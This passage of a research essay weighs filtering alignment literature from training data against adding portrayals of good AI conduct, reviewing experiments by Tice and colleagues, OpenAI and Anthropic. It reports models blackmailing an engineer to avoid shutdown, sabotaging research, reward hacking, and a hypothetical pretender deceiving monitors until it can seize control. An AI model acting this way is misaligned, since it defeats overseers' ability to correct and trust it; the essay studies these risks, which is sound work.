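Random guessing would score 50% on this test. The unfiltered model, at 45%, chose between the two actions at close to chance, and so did the model trained on extra portrayals of bad conduct. The result shows only that ordinary web text gives a model little preference for behaving well, not that it makes the model prefer to misbehave.

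Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first or second, which pushes their scores towards 50%. If the order of the options decides a share $b$ of a model's answers, and the model picks the misaligned action at a rate $m$ in the rest, its measured rate is

$$0.5\,b + (1-b)\,m$$

With most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that chose it 60% of the time would have $b = 0.2$, and a true rate of 31% would then appear as about 35%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, which could explain part of the 14-point gap between it and the filtered model, but probably not most of it.

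The gap is also weak evidence about the effect of alignment papers in particular. The filter removed about 50 billion tokens, roughly 500 times the estimated size of the alignment literature, and nobody has filtered out that literature alone and measured the effect on behaviour.

### Post-training, timing and cost

All the models received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then the same preference training. The differences between the models shrank but did not disappear. With an added instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the model trained on portrayals of good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Filtering a corpus that already contained these portrayals brought no consistent further benefit.

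The model that was trained on text about bad conduct throughout pretraining ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress bad behaviour more easily if the model already represents it clearly. Each condition had only one training run, so chance is another possible explanation.

The researchers also tried adding portrayals late, putting about 500 million synthetic tokens into midtraining alone or into a final stage of a billion tokens after midtraining. Before post-training, bad portrayals now raised misaligned choices on the article questions to 67% and 74%, well above guessing. After post-training, the rates were still about 45%, against 35% for the unfiltered model. Good portrayals in the final stage lowered the rate after post-training to 15%, close to the 13% from ten times as much synthetic text spread throughout training.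 A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without pretraining again, but bad portrayals added late seem to do more lasting harm than those spread over the whole run.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to between 45% and 47% for the models trained on good portrayals. The largest drops were in the model that had these portrayals throughout training, which fell from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning and from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. Some of these differences may be noise from single runs. The filtered model averaged 48%, but the seven tests barely cover knowledge of AI (machine learning is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU), and none of them measures skill at alignment research. Similarly, the harm from filtering out medical text showed up only when researchers tested the models on medicine.

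Other results are mixed on how robust the change is. Further fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions barely changed the rates of misaligned choices. In an earlier version of the study, which used less synthetic text and a shorter run of fine-tuning, the unfiltered model and the one with bad portrayals returned to the rates they had before post-training. Good portrayals did not protect against emergent misalignment. Every model began to give broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. This matters for a research agent because its later training may accidentally reward cheating.

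Ordinary training can also lower the rate of misaligned choices, so good scores on this test do not require special documents. Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model, whose developers added no such portrayals, made misaligned choices on 15% of the article questions. It is not a fair comparison, because that model had trained on far more text and had gone through reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over filtering

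The argument for removal predates these experiments and rests on a different concern, that a misaligned model could use what it learned from this material to fool its developers. Millidge (2023), in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, argues that such a model would need to know that it is in training, how that training works, what its overseers look for, and how to tell a test from real use. If the developers inspect its internal activity, it would also need a rough idea of how such inspection works. Alignment forums and machine learning papers contain most of this information, and a model could hardly work it all out on its own. Millidge estimates that leaving out those forums and the machine learning section of arXiv would remove about 80% of the relevant material, with little loss of general ability.

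Tice and colleagues did not test this argument. Their questions measure which of two labelled options a model tends to choose in a given situation, and a model might choose well or badly however much it knows about monitoring. To test Millidge's concern, researchers could give models trained with and without the safety literature a reason to evade a monitor, then measure how often they succeed.

Millidge anticipates the objection that a model trained without the alignment literature would be a poor alignment researcher. In response, Millidge proposes that developers first train a model this way and screen it for safety, and only then fine-tune a separate research helper on alignment work under close monitoring. Developers would still hide some information from the helper, such as the exact tests they use on their models.

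How well this would work depends on how much the developer removes. If only the alignment literature is removed, late training could probably restore it, because it is so small. Removing machine learning papers as well would be much harder to make up for, since the helper needs that background to understand alignment papers. The models filtered for biology did not catch up after a short round of fine-tuning, and a helper trained without machine learning papers probably would not either.

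Screening would only show that the model was safe before it learned how developers test models, and Millidge expects this knowledge to make a model more dangerous. The developer would then have to screen the model again, using tests it may now recognise. An agent with a search tool could also read the filtered-out papers while it worked, so the filter would protect tests done without web access more than it would protect research.

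By 2026, supporters of filtering had added the argument about expectations to the one about dangerous knowledge. Some urged developers to remove or down-weight much of the safety discussion and hostile AI characters from fiction, and to add millions of documents about AI systems that help and protect people. They cite the fall from 45% to 31%, although most of the text behind that result was not safety research.

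The researchers who ran the experiment said they did not expect to recommend filtering, because it could badly damage a model's understanding of AI. Such a model would be less useful for automated alignment research and might give policymakers poor advice about AI risks. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, later described the benefit of filtering as modest and limited to a simple test. He thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but doubts it is necessarily the most important risk.

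Other critics argue that a model needs to know about failures in order to avoid them. Their main example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. A model that has never read about reward hacking might stumble on it less often, but it tries so many actions during reinforcement learning that it will probably find a flawed test eventually and be rewarded for exploiting it. If it has read that developers regard some exploits as harmless flaws in a test and others as cheating, it has some basis for interpreting what it did. Without that context, it may draw a broader and worse lesson from the reward. A related argument is that models that help build other models should know that alignment is difficult, because a model that believed otherwise might create a dangerous successor or help a user do so.

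These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The model trained on text about bad conduct throughout pretraining responded better to post-training, which is consistent with the arguments, but the models trained on such text only late in training did not.

A narrower filter would avoid some of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be worthwhile for material such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor models' written reasoning. O'Brien has raised a similar worry about detailed public reports on a recent incident involving OpenAI, which future models will be trained on unless someone filters them out. It is unclear how much such reports would help a misaligned model, but they are among the most useful documents for a researcher who wants to prevent the next incident. Even a narrow filter would therefore remove material that a model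 needs to do alignment research well.

### How far good conduct generalises

The synthetic documents closely resembled the article questions, and even the textbook questions had the same two-option format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents under more realistic conditions. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good conduct (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad conduct, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

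On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study and all three chose well more often. In seven tests based on conversations, the model trained on text about good conduct and the one trained on text about bad conduct usually scored about the same. The first did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, and the second did better on a set of prompts about human well-being. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as a coding problem it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

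Models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the untouched model in every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that this may be due to training on any text about alignment, rather than to the particular choices in the documents. If so, alignment papers might improve behaviour even though they describe so many failures. The researchers also raise the possibility that such documents could make a model better at recognising tests without improving its behaviour outside them. This concern applies more strongly to alignment papers, because they describe real tests in far more detail.

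Anthropic had more success with different text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when a model had to act as an agent, it relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

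The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, together with stories about AI characters who follow it. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an assistant refuses temptations much like those in their tests. Training on these lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient dataset contained three million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own. It matched the results of 85 million tokens of transcripts close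 to the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it.

Several differences could explain why Anthropic's documents helped and OpenAI's did not. OpenAI's set shows an AI making good choices in a series of situations, while Anthropic's explains principles and describes a character with the model's own name. Anthropic's later training also included examples of harmless behaviour, which could have built on what the documents taught. The two results partly agree, because good portrayals also helped on OpenAI's blackmail test, which is a version of the scenario Anthropic studied.

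Stories on their own have given conflicting results. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. In Anthropic's experiments, 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. Anthropic used more capable models (Claude), and its stories narrated a character's reasoning in more detail, but nobody has tested which difference mattered.

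The Anthropic results do not establish that such training works broadly. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the earlier study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

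Some critics doubt that portrayals of good conduct could ever rule out the most dangerous kind of model, one that behaves well only until it has a safe opportunity not to. They treat training as roughly a process of weighing hypotheses. If $A$ is the hypothesis that the AI in a set of documents $D$ is sincere, and $S$ the hypothesis that it is pretending, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(S)}$$

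A patient pretender would act exactly like a sincere AI in nearly every story, so the middle ratio is close to 1 and the documents barely change the odds. Defenders reply that developers can write documents set long after deployment, in which an AI has passed up many chances to seize control, and that such documents would be less likely if the AI were pretending. But a pretender might also pass up those chances while waiting for one it knew was not a test, and no training document can provide that. Real training only approximates this kind of reasoning, so the argument is inconclusive, but it is a reason to take only limited reassurance from a low score on a set of hypothetical choices.

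### Research papers and stories of good conduct

A developer could add technical alignment text to improve a model's knowledge, or portrayals of good conduct to improve its behaviour. The experiments tested only portrayals of conduct. Many of the synthetic documents take the form of research papers, but their findings are invented. One document in the set about bad conduct is a fictional news feature about a study in which an AI monitor does not report a security flaw. A model could train on thousands of these documents without learning anything that would help it design an experiment.

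The effect of real alignment papers on behaviour is much less clear. A paper on deception usually reports how researchers provoked it, how often it occurred and what reduced it. Training on such papers may teach a model to see deception as a fault to correct, or it may just strengthen the association between AI and deception. The one public attempt to train a large model on the literature was too small to settle the question.

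Developers tend to save small, valuable sources for midtraining, the stage at which portrayals of bad conduct did lasting harm when they made up about 1% of the data. Twenty copies of the alignment literature would make up about 2% of a 100-billion-token midtraining mix. If papers about misbehaving models affected a model as those portrayals did, midtraining would be the riskiest stage for the model's behaviour, even though it suits a small specialist source. Spreading the papers through pretraining would be cautious, as would adding portrayals of good conduct to the same mix. Synthetic expansion of alignment papers needs particular care, because a generator prompted to write a case study about scheming could easily produce the kind of portrayal that caused the harm.

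One of Anthropic's results does apply to teaching knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the same facts about the constitution, presented either as documents or as conversations. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and made up less. The researchers suspect that models usually gain knowledge from documents, whereas conversations mainly teach them how to respond and may even teach them to make up answers on the subject. This suggests presenting alignment findings as documents too. Knowledge and conduct might also improve together, since the models that recalled the constitution best tended to blackmail least. However, alignment papers describe how other models behave, not how the model being trained on them should behave.

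### The options compared

No experiment has measured how any of these choices affects skill at alignment research, so every entry in the last column is an expectation. Where the middle column gives two figures, they are the shares of misaligned choices on the article questions before and after post-training.

| Option | Evidence about behaviour | Expected effect on alignment research |
|---|---|---|
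| Keep the text as it is | 45% and 35% (Tice and colleagues) | Keeps what models can learn now |
| Filter all text about AI | 31% and 31% (Tice and colleagues) | Serious loss of alignment and machine learning knowledge |
| Filter only the details of tests and monitoring | Untested | Some loss in work on evaluation and oversight |
| Add portrayals of good conduct | 9% and 13% (Tice and colleagues); no consistent gain in conversation or agent tests (OpenAI); with constitution documents, blackmail down from 65% to 19% (Kutasov and colleagues) | Little change |
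| Add technical alignment text | Untested, apart from one small project without measurements | Better recall; effect on judgement unknown |
| Label documents about misbehaviour | Untested for alignment text | Keeps the knowledge |
| Train a separate research model | Untested | Depends on how much late training can restore |

Labelling means keeping a document but marking it, for example with a special token or a preface explaining that it describes a failure. OpenAI cites earlier work in which models benefited from undesirable text when it came with such context. O'Brien and his collaborators are working on a related idea, in which midtraining documents explain away misbehaviour that later training might accidentally reward. He reports modestly positive results but does not think the method is ready for commercial models.

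A developer may not need a second full training run to create a separate research model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method that confines knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to particular modules of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. In principle, a company could put the details of its safety tests in such a module and switch it on only for trusted research. But this would concentrate the risk in the research model without removing it, and that model's conduct may matter most because it would help design the tests for its successors.

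A developer can combine several of these options by keeping the literature, adding good portrayals and holding back the details of a few tests. The evidence favours adding good portrayals over broad filtering, because adding them improved behaviour more and removed no knowledge that a researcher might need.

The effect of technical text is untested, but an experiment to measure it would be fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues have released their models, including the filtered and unfiltered pair. Researchers could continue training both on alignment papers, and train further copies on the same amount of other machine learning text. They could then compare the models on the behavioural questions and on a test of alignment knowledge that small models can partly pass, such as telling real abstracts from altered ones. At the original study's rate of about 20,000 GPU-hours for a full run, training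 on a billion tokens (roughly ten copies of the literature) would take about 36 GPU-hours per model. That is about $60 at the price Tice and colleagues assumed, and repeating their post-training would add a few hundred dollars.
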